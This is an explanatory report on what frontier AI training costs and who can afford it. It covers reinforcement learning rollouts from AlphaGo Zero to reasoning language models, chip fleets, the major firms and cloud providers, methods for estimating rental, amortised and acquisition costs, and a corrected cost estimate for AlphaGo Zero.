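# The cost and concentration of computing power for frontier AI: who can afford the largest reinforcement learning runs

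## Reinforcement learning, chips and the firms that train frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems of their time, need more computing power, or compute, to train, study and run their systems than most organisations can buy. The compute used to train frontier language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to running estimates in *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Part of that compute goes into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts to earn more of it.

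The cost of a large RL run depends heavily on who owns the chips. The essay *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) put the price of repeating one experiment with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, at about $35 million in rented computing. DeepMind, which ran the experiment, belonged to Google's parent company, and Google designed and owned the chips and set the rental price, so DeepMind's own cost was different. Google probably paid less per hour than its customers did, though it first had to pay to develop the chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* also draws this distinction. The difference matters for competition between firms that rent at the public rate and rivals that own their machines. It also matters for regulation, because some laws single out AI models by the amount of compute used to train them.

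### How a program learns from its own games

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The parameters start at random values, so the first games are nearly random.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program improves from there. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined; the network evaluates that position once, and the program averages the result into its estimates for the moves that led there. The program then picks among the moves that the simulations visited most. When the game ends, the rules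 of Go supply the reward: +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term shrinks as the forecasts get better. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities, p, approach the search's probabilities, π. The last term, with a small constant c, keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, learning to imitate it makes the network stronger, which in turn improves the search in the next games.

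In self-play, a reinforcement learning system produces its training games by playing against itself, so it needs no records of human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, present this as the method's main attraction, since human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. However, self-play needs a great deal of compute. In the longer of two runs, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over about 40 days. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

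A rollout is one complete attempt at a task or game, generated so that the system can learn from the result. Each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games was a rollout in this sense. In older Go programs, the word meant a fast random game played to judge a position. AlphaGo Zero does not use rollouts of that kind.

### Why most of the compute goes into generating rollouts

The published figures for the 40-day run suggest that playing the games took roughly 500 times as much arithmetic as learning from them. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes an average game of 211 moves, which gives about 6.1 billion moves across 29 million games. With 1,600 simulations for each move, the network had to evaluate up to 9.8 trillion positions. For the updates, DeepMind fed the network 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion positions. Learning from a position takes roughly three times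 as much arithmetic as evaluating it, because the computer has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change.

DeepMind accordingly used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate games for AlphaZero and 64 to train the network (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The 64 were of a newer generation, so the 78-to-1 ratio of chips overstates the ratio of computing power. Search raised the finished AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning.

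Before reinforcement learning, language models go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Developers collect and clean existing text once, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and then spend nearly all of the compute on passing those tokens through the model and adjusting its parameters. Reflection AI, an American start-up, pretrained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

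Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, as part of what developers call post-training, and the model has to produce much of its own training material. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model receives a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software faults, and makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each. A checker or a second model scores the attempts. In one common method, the training program subtracts the task's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then counts for about +1.7 in the update and each failure for about −0.6, which makes the successful reasoning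 more likely next time. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although the developer has paid for eight rollouts.

Generating an answer here involves no search with 1,600 simulations, and by a common rule of thumb it takes less arithmetic than learning from the answer, at about two operations per parameter for each token instead of about six. But generation usually takes more chip time. The model writes its answer one token after another, and for each token the chip must fetch the parameters from memory again, which takes longer than the arithmetic. During the update, the whole answer is already available, so the chip can process its tokens together. Attempts also differ in length. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, chips that finish early stand idle until the longest attempt is done.

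Gholipour and colleagues collected earlier measurements from systems in which the update waits in this way. Generation took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time for each training step. In their own smaller tests it took 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning, so the share depends on the workload.

Reflection ran generation and updating at the same time on separate chips, so the split is measured in chips rather than hours. At its peak, the system used 8,576 GPUs to generate rollouts and 1,920 to update the model, so generation took 82% of the GPUs. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, describes a more uneven split. For its smaller reasoning model, the institute used seven machines for generation and two for updating, and the two updating machines spent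 about three quarters of the time waiting for data. Excluding that waiting time, generation used about 14 times as much compute as updating.

A developer has to keep generating new rollouts during training, whereas it can store a collection of text and use it repeatedly. Each update changes the model, so attempts by an older version become a poorer guide to what the current one should do. Developers tolerate some delay between generating rollouts and training on them because it keeps their chips busy.

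### Chips, chip-hours and FLOP

Almost all of this work runs on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics. Nvidia now sells its most powerful GPUs for use in data centres. Google has its own design, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it uses and also rents to customers. Customers pay for compute by the chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour.

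The size of a run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Calculating this total from the chips used also requires the utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves.

Running 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPU that dominated AI training after its launch in late 2022, for 28 days takes 10,000 × 28 × 24 = 6.72 million chip-hours, or about 24 billion chip-seconds. At its peak, an H100 performs about 1,970 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that saves time at some loss of precision. The fleet would therefore perform 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed, 1.4 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 4.8 × 10²⁴ at 10%. A firm that rents the chips pays for 6.72 million chip-hours in every case, so low utilisation makes each useful operation more expensive. A count of FLOP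 alone can therefore make a run with a lot of generation look cheaper than it was.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert whole fleets into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPUv7, one of Google's recent models, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, is 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip. The measure leaves out memory speed, which matters a good deal for generating rollouts, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may not produce rollouts at the same rate.

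### The firms

Some of the largest developers sit inside a company that owns data centres. Google DeepMind, whose predecessor built AlphaGo Zero, can use some of Google's chips, but Google rents many to customers and needs others for its own products. Meta Superintelligence Labs is in a similar position at Meta. SpaceXAI grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre, with a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

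OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies they rent from. It puts the compute of each of the five American developers named so far at between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Training uses only part of this compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and the other half to run its models for users.

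Smaller developers work with far less computing power. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, helped establish reinforcement learning as a way to train reasoning. American export rules have repeatedly restricted which Nvidia chips Chinese firms may buy. Reflection, a small American developer, rents computing power for $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

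Cloud providers own data centres and sell the use of them. The largest, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are known as hyperscalers, a term that also covers Meta. CoreWeave specialises in AI chips. SpaceX has also become a provider and now makes more than half its money from this business, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Although Google is one of the largest cloud providers, it also rents from SpaceX and will pay $920 million a month, according to *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (Moon, 2026).

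Nvidia sells the most AI chips, with AMD as a smaller competitor. Amazon designs its own chip, Trainium, and Huawei and Cambricon supply the Chinese market. Google does the general design of its TPUs, and Broadcom does the detailed engineering and orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s. Until recently, outside firms could only rent TPUs, but Google and Broadcom have decided to sell them directly as well, and Anthropic is among the buyers.

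## What the cost of a training run can mean

A published figure for the cost of a model may refer to the bill for renting GPUs, the value that owned GPUs lose, the purchase price of the machines, or the cost of the whole research effort behind the model. A start-up that rents GPUs for a training run pays the bill, while a hyperscaler that uses its own still has them afterwards, though they are worth less. For GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, the figure ranges from $40 million to $800 million depending on which definition is used.

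*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs in several of these ways. In the table, "final training run" means the run that produced the released model, not the experiments before it.

| Cost | What it includes | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cost | Chip-hours of the final run at a cloud provider's price | Roughly $80 million |
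| Amortised cost | Value that the hardware loses during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Acquisition cost | Purchase price of all the hardware that the run needs | $800 million |
| Development cost | Final run, experiments, failed attempts and research staff | $90 million for hardware, plus energy and staff |

The rental figure is based on the assumption that GPT-4 was typical of the models in the study, for which rental estimates were on average about twice as high as amortised ones.

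### Rental cost and amortised cost

The formula for rental cost has two terms:

Rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Rental prices are hard to determine. Cottier and colleagues collected 90 of them from 2015 to 2023 and asked several cloud providers for quotes, which were negotiable and could be far below the public list price. They therefore used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment by default, even for developers that may have rented for less time.

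Amortised cost takes more steps. It begins with the price of a chip, to which Cottier and colleagues add the rest of the server (a factor of about 1.64) and the network that connects the servers. The network accounts for about 19% of the cost of a whole cluster, so they divide by 0.81, which is the same as multiplying by 1.23. The result is the acquisition cost per chip. By the time training starts, the chip has already lost some of its value:

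Start value = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.14 is a rate of depreciation in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year. It means that a chip keeps about 72% of its value each year, because 10^0.14 is 1.38 and 1 ÷ 1.38 is 0.72. Cottier and colleagues took the rate from the improvement in GPUs: if a dollar buys 38% more performance next year, this year's chip should sell for correspondingly less. The run then bears the loss of value for the hours it uses:

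Amortised hardware cost ≈ start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. The formula is a linear approximation, so for a run of a full year it gives a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%. The difference hardly matters for most runs, which are much shorter.

Energy is an additional cost. It equals the electricity price multiplied by the hardware's rated power, the average share of that power it draws, a factor for cooling and power distribution, and the chip-hours. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power and that cooling and distribution add 10% in a hyperscaler's data centre, or 25% elsewhere.

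Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. With its share of the server and network, it cost about $30,600, and a year later it was worth $22,200 by the formula. Each hour of use costs $22,200 ÷ 8,760 × 0.32, or about 82 cents. If the chip and its share of the server have a rated power of 800 watts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds about 5 cents an hour.

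BigScience, a research collaboration, used 1.16 million A100-hours on 384 chips to train its open language model BLOOM. At 87 cents per A100-hour, that is $1.0 million. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost at $0.8 million to $0.9 million and the rental cost at $2.0 million. Buying the 384 chips with servers and network would have cost almost $12 million at the 2020 price.

Rental prices are higher than the amortised estimate partly because they include the provider's profit. They also cover costs that the estimate leaves out, such as buildings, maintenance staff, interest on loans and hours when nobody uses the chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues note in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that rental prices therefore overstate the cost for developers that own their hardware. But an owner also has to pay for buildings and idle hours, so its full cost is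 probably somewhat above the amortised estimate.

Neither method was consistently closer to the actual cost in the few available checks. BLOOM's whole project had a budget of about €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million, closer to the amortised estimate. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3, gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million was closer to that figure, while the amortised estimate of $0.7 million was about a third of it.

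For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the amortised estimate. For GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, that range is $12 million to $160 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours and the price of the chips. The depreciation rate matters less. Lowering it to 0.10 reduces the estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increases them by 10%. Faster depreciation means the run uses up a larger share of the chip's value, but also that the chip is worth less when the run begins. The price of Google's TPUs is also uncertain, because Google did not sell them during the study period. The researchers averaged an estimate of the manufacturing cost with the price of a comparable GPU, which was about four times as high, to get roughly $5,000 per chip.

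Prices in 2026 have not followed the steady decline in the formula. By the formula, an H100 bought in late 2022 should have lost about 70% of its value by now, but in spring 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. A comparison by IntuitionLabs shows that Amazon raised its rate for prepaid H100 capacity from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October, while the smaller provider Lambda charged $3.99. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which states that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. At these prices, chips keep more of their value than the formula predicts. The owner loses less through depreciation but gives up more rental income whenever it uses the chips itself.

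### Why the hardware costs so much more than the run

Acquisition cost is the cost per chip multiplied by the number of chips. It is 20 times the amortised cost for GPT-4, and 10 to 100 times across the models in the study, because a training run uses up only a small part of the chips' value. Suppose a developer uses two-year-old chips for three months. Under the depreciation formula, the chips start the run with about 52% of their original value and lose about 8% of that during the run. The run therefore uses up about 4% of the purchase price, or $33 million for hardware that cost $800 million.

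The chips keep their remaining value and can be used for other work or sold. But someone has to provide the $800 million before training can start, and bear the risk that the chips become obsolete early. For OpenAI, this was Microsoft, which owned the data centres OpenAI used in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Acquisition cost is also the easiest of the four to estimate, because it does not depend on how long the run lasted. Cottier and colleagues consider their figures for GPUs accurate to within a factor of two, which means a range of $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4.

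### From FLOP to dollars

Developers rarely publish their chip-hours. Outsiders can often estimate the total FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and then work back to a price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Rental cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

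Their peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. This is the speed of Nvidia's H800, a relative of the H100 with slower connections, in 16-bit arithmetic, and it is half the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, the calculation goes as follows:

- Each chip performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 = 2.47 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.
- The run takes 10²⁵ ÷ (2.47 × 10¹⁴) = 4.04 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
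- Dividing by 3,600 gives 11.2 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, the run costs about $22 million.

Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15% and 35% in pretraining and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour, so 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining could cost between $12 million and $56 million. Lambda's October 2026 rate of $3.99 would double the central estimate to $45 million. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning.

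The largest run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4 run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is 50 times the compute of the example run, so at the same utilisation and price it would take 560 million chip-hours, which would cost $1.1 billion to rent. An owner's amortised cost would be about half that if the usual ratio between rental and amortised cost holds.

### Experiments, failed attempts and staff

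The final run comes after a long series of smaller ones. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, restart runs that fail and train models the company never releases. To estimate the compute for all this, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2.

The assumption that developing a model takes 2.2 times the compute of its final training run is based on a handful of cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took at least 14% as much compute as the main model, which certainly understates the compute used for all the experiments. OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. In BigScience's project, about 63% of the compute went into models smaller than BLOOM, which implies a factor of 2.7. The estimate of $90 million for GPT-4's hardware over its whole development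 follows almost directly from the assumption, since 2.2 times the $40 million for the final run is $88 million, so it is not independent evidence of what OpenAI spent on experiments.

The researchers estimated staff costs by counting the people credited on each paper, estimating how much of their time they gave to the project and multiplying by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including company shares. Staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, or 19% to 33% without the shares. Gemini Ultra had the highest proportion, partly because Google credited 941 people and its own TPUs made the hardware cheap. Hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of development cost in the four models, so GPT-4's total would be between $140 million and $190 million.

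The share for staff is slightly lower in company accounts for 2025. Epoch AI took figures from the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in nine months, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in six. Staff made up 25% and 28% of their combined spending on research compute and staff, even though the staff costs cover the whole company, not only researchers.

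Denain and Wu used the same kind of documents to find out how much of a company's research compute goes into final runs. They compared the two Chinese companies with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
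| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' own accounts. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns, so final runs may make up less than 12.3% of the true total. Denain and Wu used the formula above to estimate the cost of the final runs from the FLOP of each released model. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for compute some months before it releases a model.

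The error bars come from repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unknown FLOP counts. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for all models, so if the assumed price is too low, it is too low for every model and the errors do not cancel out. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the rest of the company, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

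The OpenAI figures rest on press reports of documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the research amount was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. GPT-4.5 was the largest final run. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per H100 per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion. Even the higher amount is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere does not depend on the exact cost of this run.

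These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's experiments achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would have accounted for about 18% of the FLOP.

Total research compute cost about 10 times as much as final runs at OpenAI, 8 times as much at Z.ai and 4.4 times as much at MiniMax, all above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Part of the gap arises because the earlier study estimated the compute behind one model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research, including work that may only benefit later models. Still, the older factor now looks low for a company at the frontier. With a factor of 10, GPT-4's $40 million would imply about $400 million of compute instead of $90 million. OpenAI's 2024 ratio may no longer apply,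 since the company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

### Which cost to use for which question

The price of repeating a known run is the rental cost of the final run, such as the $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero. That figure holds only if the recipe is available and works the first time, and a provider has enough chips to rent out.

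Rental cost is a poor guide to the barrier to entry. A company that wants to train its own frontier model must also pay for experiments and researchers, although it may be able to skip some experiments if others have published what works. To buy the hardware, it must raise the acquisition cost in advance. Renting avoids that payment, but the cheaper rates usually require the company to commit to several years of payments, which it owes whether or not the model succeeds.

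Profitability depends on how revenue compares with the full cost of developing and running models, with hardware amortised over its useful life. According to figures Epoch AI took from press reports, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion running its models for customers, which left $1.8 billion. It also spent $4.1 billion on research compute. If final training runs made up a tenth of that, as at OpenAI the year before, they cost $410 million, and counting only those runs would give a surplus of about $1.4 billion. Counting all research compute gives a shortfall of $2.3 billion, before staff costs.

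### How fast the costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released. Rental cost grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, so the choice between the two methods changes the level of the estimates much more than the trend. When they excluded models trained on TPUs, whose prices are uncertain, amortised cost grew by a factor of about 3 a year.

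Other estimates differ mainly because they cover other models and years. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that costs for large systems grew only 1.6 times a year, though its sample had just 25 of them. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found growth equivalent to 2.8 times a year for the largest models. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5 times a year. This fits the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year and 5 ÷ 1.49 is about 3.4. Over three years, costs rise 14-fold at 2.4 times a year and 43-fold at 3.5 times a year.

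At the slower rate, Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to reach an amortised cost of about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The highest cost has risen more slowly. Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows a roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4, or a doubling each year. That would put the most expensive run at around $400 million.

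The slower rise of the record does not necessarily contradict the faster trend. GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time, so growth measured from it looks slow. Epoch AI noticed in 2023 that AlphaGo Zero and a related Go program, both far above the trend of their day, had lowered its estimate of growth for large systems in the same way. The record also depends on which models have enough public information for an estimate, so a more expensive run could be missing from it. Finally, it depends on which cost is counted. On the assumptions used above, renting the chips for Grok 4 would already have cost more than $1 billion.

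## What the large game-playing runs cost

Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI trained four game-playing systems on an unusually large scale: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. Neither company published what it paid, but both reported how many chips they used or how many games their systems played. Google began renting TPUs to outside customers in February 2018, so the runs are easiest to compare by what their computing would have cost to rent at 2018 prices.

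### The $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games with a network of 20 two-layer blocks. The 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network of 40 blocks. Silver and colleagues report that each move used 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds in the shorter run. They do not say how many machines played the games.

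The calculation in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* fills this gap by working backwards from the number of games. For the three-day run, it goes as follows:

- 4.9 million games × 211 moves = 1.03 billion moves.
- At 0.4 seconds a move, they take 414 million seconds of machine time, or 114,878 hours.
- Three days have 259,200 seconds, so about 1,595 machines must have played at the same time.
- With four TPUs in each machine, that makes 6,380 TPUs and 459,511 TPU-hours.
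- At $6.50 per TPU-hour, the run costs $2.99 million.

For the 40-day run, the calculation assumes that a network with twice as many layers takes twice as long per move, or 0.8 seconds. The 29 million games then take 1.36 million machine-hours. With four TPUs per machine at $6.50 per TPU-hour, the estimated cost is $35.4 million.

Some press coverage greatly understated the scale of the training. Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017) reported that DeepMind trained the program on one machine with four TPUs. Such a machine could make only 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games. Silver and colleagues mention the four TPUs when describing how the finished program plays matches.

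Several inputs to the $35.4 million estimate are guesses. The average of 211 moves per game does not come from DeepMind, whose program resigned most lost games early to save computing time. The blog post *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017) assumes 250 moves, which would raise the estimate to $41.9 million. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019), OpenAI's paper on OpenAI Five, gives 150 moves as the usual length of a Go game, which would lower the estimate to $25.1 million.

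The figure of 0.8 seconds per search is also uncertain. DeepMind allowed 0.4 seconds per search when it measured the larger network's progress in test games. If the training games ran at that speed too, the cost falls by half, to $17.7 million. The number of machines is weak evidence for the longer time, because DeepMind may well have kept the same machines for the three-day and 40-day runs. At 0.8 seconds, the 40-day run needs 1,416 machines, close to the 1,595 for the three-day run, but at 0.4 seconds it needs only 708.

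The estimate also leaves out some small costs. After every 1,000 updates, DeepMind tested the new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them. Over 3.1 million updates, that is 1.24 million test games, or about 4% of the number of training games. The updates ran on 64 GPUs. If these were Nvidia P100s, which cost $1.46 an hour on Google's cloud according to InfoQ (2018), 40 days of use would cost about $90,000.

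### Chips per game and the price per chip

The largest problem is the multiplication by four TPUs and $6.50, which is correct only if each game occupied a whole machine and $6.50 was the price of a single chip.

AlphaZero can be used to test the assumption about machines, because DeepMind published the number of chips and games. In Go, it played 21 million games in 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs, and each search of 800 simulations took 0.2 seconds, according to Silver and colleagues. That is 4,000 simulations a second, the same speed as in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. At 211 moves a game, about 7,200 searches must have been running at any time. If each had occupied four TPUs, DeepMind would have needed 29,000, almost six times as many as it had. At 150 moves a game, the number of searches falls to about 5,100, or about one per chip. The result for chess is similar. AlphaZero played 44 million games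 in nine hours, with 0.04 seconds for each search, so at 80 moves a game about 4,300 searches ran at once on the 5,000 chips.

AlphaGo Zero's training games therefore probably used about one chip each, and a machine with four chips could play several games at once. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* also counts one chip per search and estimates roughly 2,000 TPUs for the three-day run. It reports that Aja Huang of the DeepMind team confirmed the number. The confirmation is second-hand, but 2,000 fits the AlphaZero figures much better than 6,380 does. With one chip per game, the 40-day run takes 1.36 million chip-hours instead of 5.44 million, and the cost at $6.50 per chip-hour falls to $8.8 million.

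The price is wrong as well. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* quotes Google's announcement of a price of $6.50 an hour for a "Cloud TPU", a board with four chips and a combined peak speed of 180 trillion FLOP per second. A single chip therefore cost about $1.63 an hour. If AlphaGo Zero's machine with four TPUs was equivalent to one such board, the 40-day run again costs $8.8 million.

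Applying both corrections gives $2.2 million, which is not what the run cost because the chips were different. Google rented out boards of second-generation TPUs, whereas DeepMind generated AlphaZero's games on first-generation TPUs and probably did the same for AlphaGo Zero a few months earlier. Oh (2018) explains in *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* that the first generation was a card for running finished networks. TOP500, a site that covers supercomputing, notes that Google kept its TPUs for internal use until February 2018. An outsider could not rent the chips DeepMind had used and would have needed enough of the newer ones to do the same work.

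The network's structure determines how much computation it needs. Each layer computes 256 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board, and each number depends on 256 inputs from the point itself and 256 from each of its eight neighbours.

- One layer needs 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 = 213 million multiplications and about as many additions, or 0.43 billion FLOP.
- The larger network has 80 such layers, so evaluating one position takes about 34 billion FLOP.
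- The 40-day run evaluated up to 9.8 trillion positions, for a total of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Searching 1,600 positions in 0.8 seconds required 68 trillion FLOP per second. That is more than the 45 trillion peak of a single second-generation chip, but only 38% of the peak of a board with four of them. A renter would therefore have needed about one board per game, which brings the price back to about $8.8 million. At 33% utilisation, the board performs 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, and the run takes 1.56 million board-hours and costs $10.1 million.

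The original estimate is therefore about three or four times too high. The same correction reduces the estimated cost of the three-day run from $2.99 million to about $750,000.

### Other estimates for AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute of well-known systems in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero had the highest estimate, about 300,000 times that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

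The estimate of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP is about half of the 3.3 × 10²³ calculated from the network's layers. OpenAI wanted its estimates to be correct within a factor of two to three, so the two results are compatible. At the 33% utilisation OpenAI usually assumed for GPUs, the lower estimate would cost $4.9 million on rented boards. A range of $5 million to $10 million covers both estimates.

Carey used two estimates to put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run, at about $10 million. For the first, he cited a press report in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the hardware had cost as much as $35 million and was also used for other projects. Allowing for this other use and for electricity, Carey arrived at $10 million to $30 million. For the second, he divided the $35 million rental estimate by ten, assuming that Google's internal costs were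 a tenth of its public prices, and got about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million with experiments.

The two $35 million figures are unrelated. Hassabis meant an acquisition cost, while the rental estimate covers 40 days of use. Carey's calculation from the rental price also includes the fourfold overcount, and his factor of ten for Google's own costs is a guess. OpenAI's estimate of hardware prices was lower. It believed the machines used for the largest runs of the time cost less than $10 million to buy.

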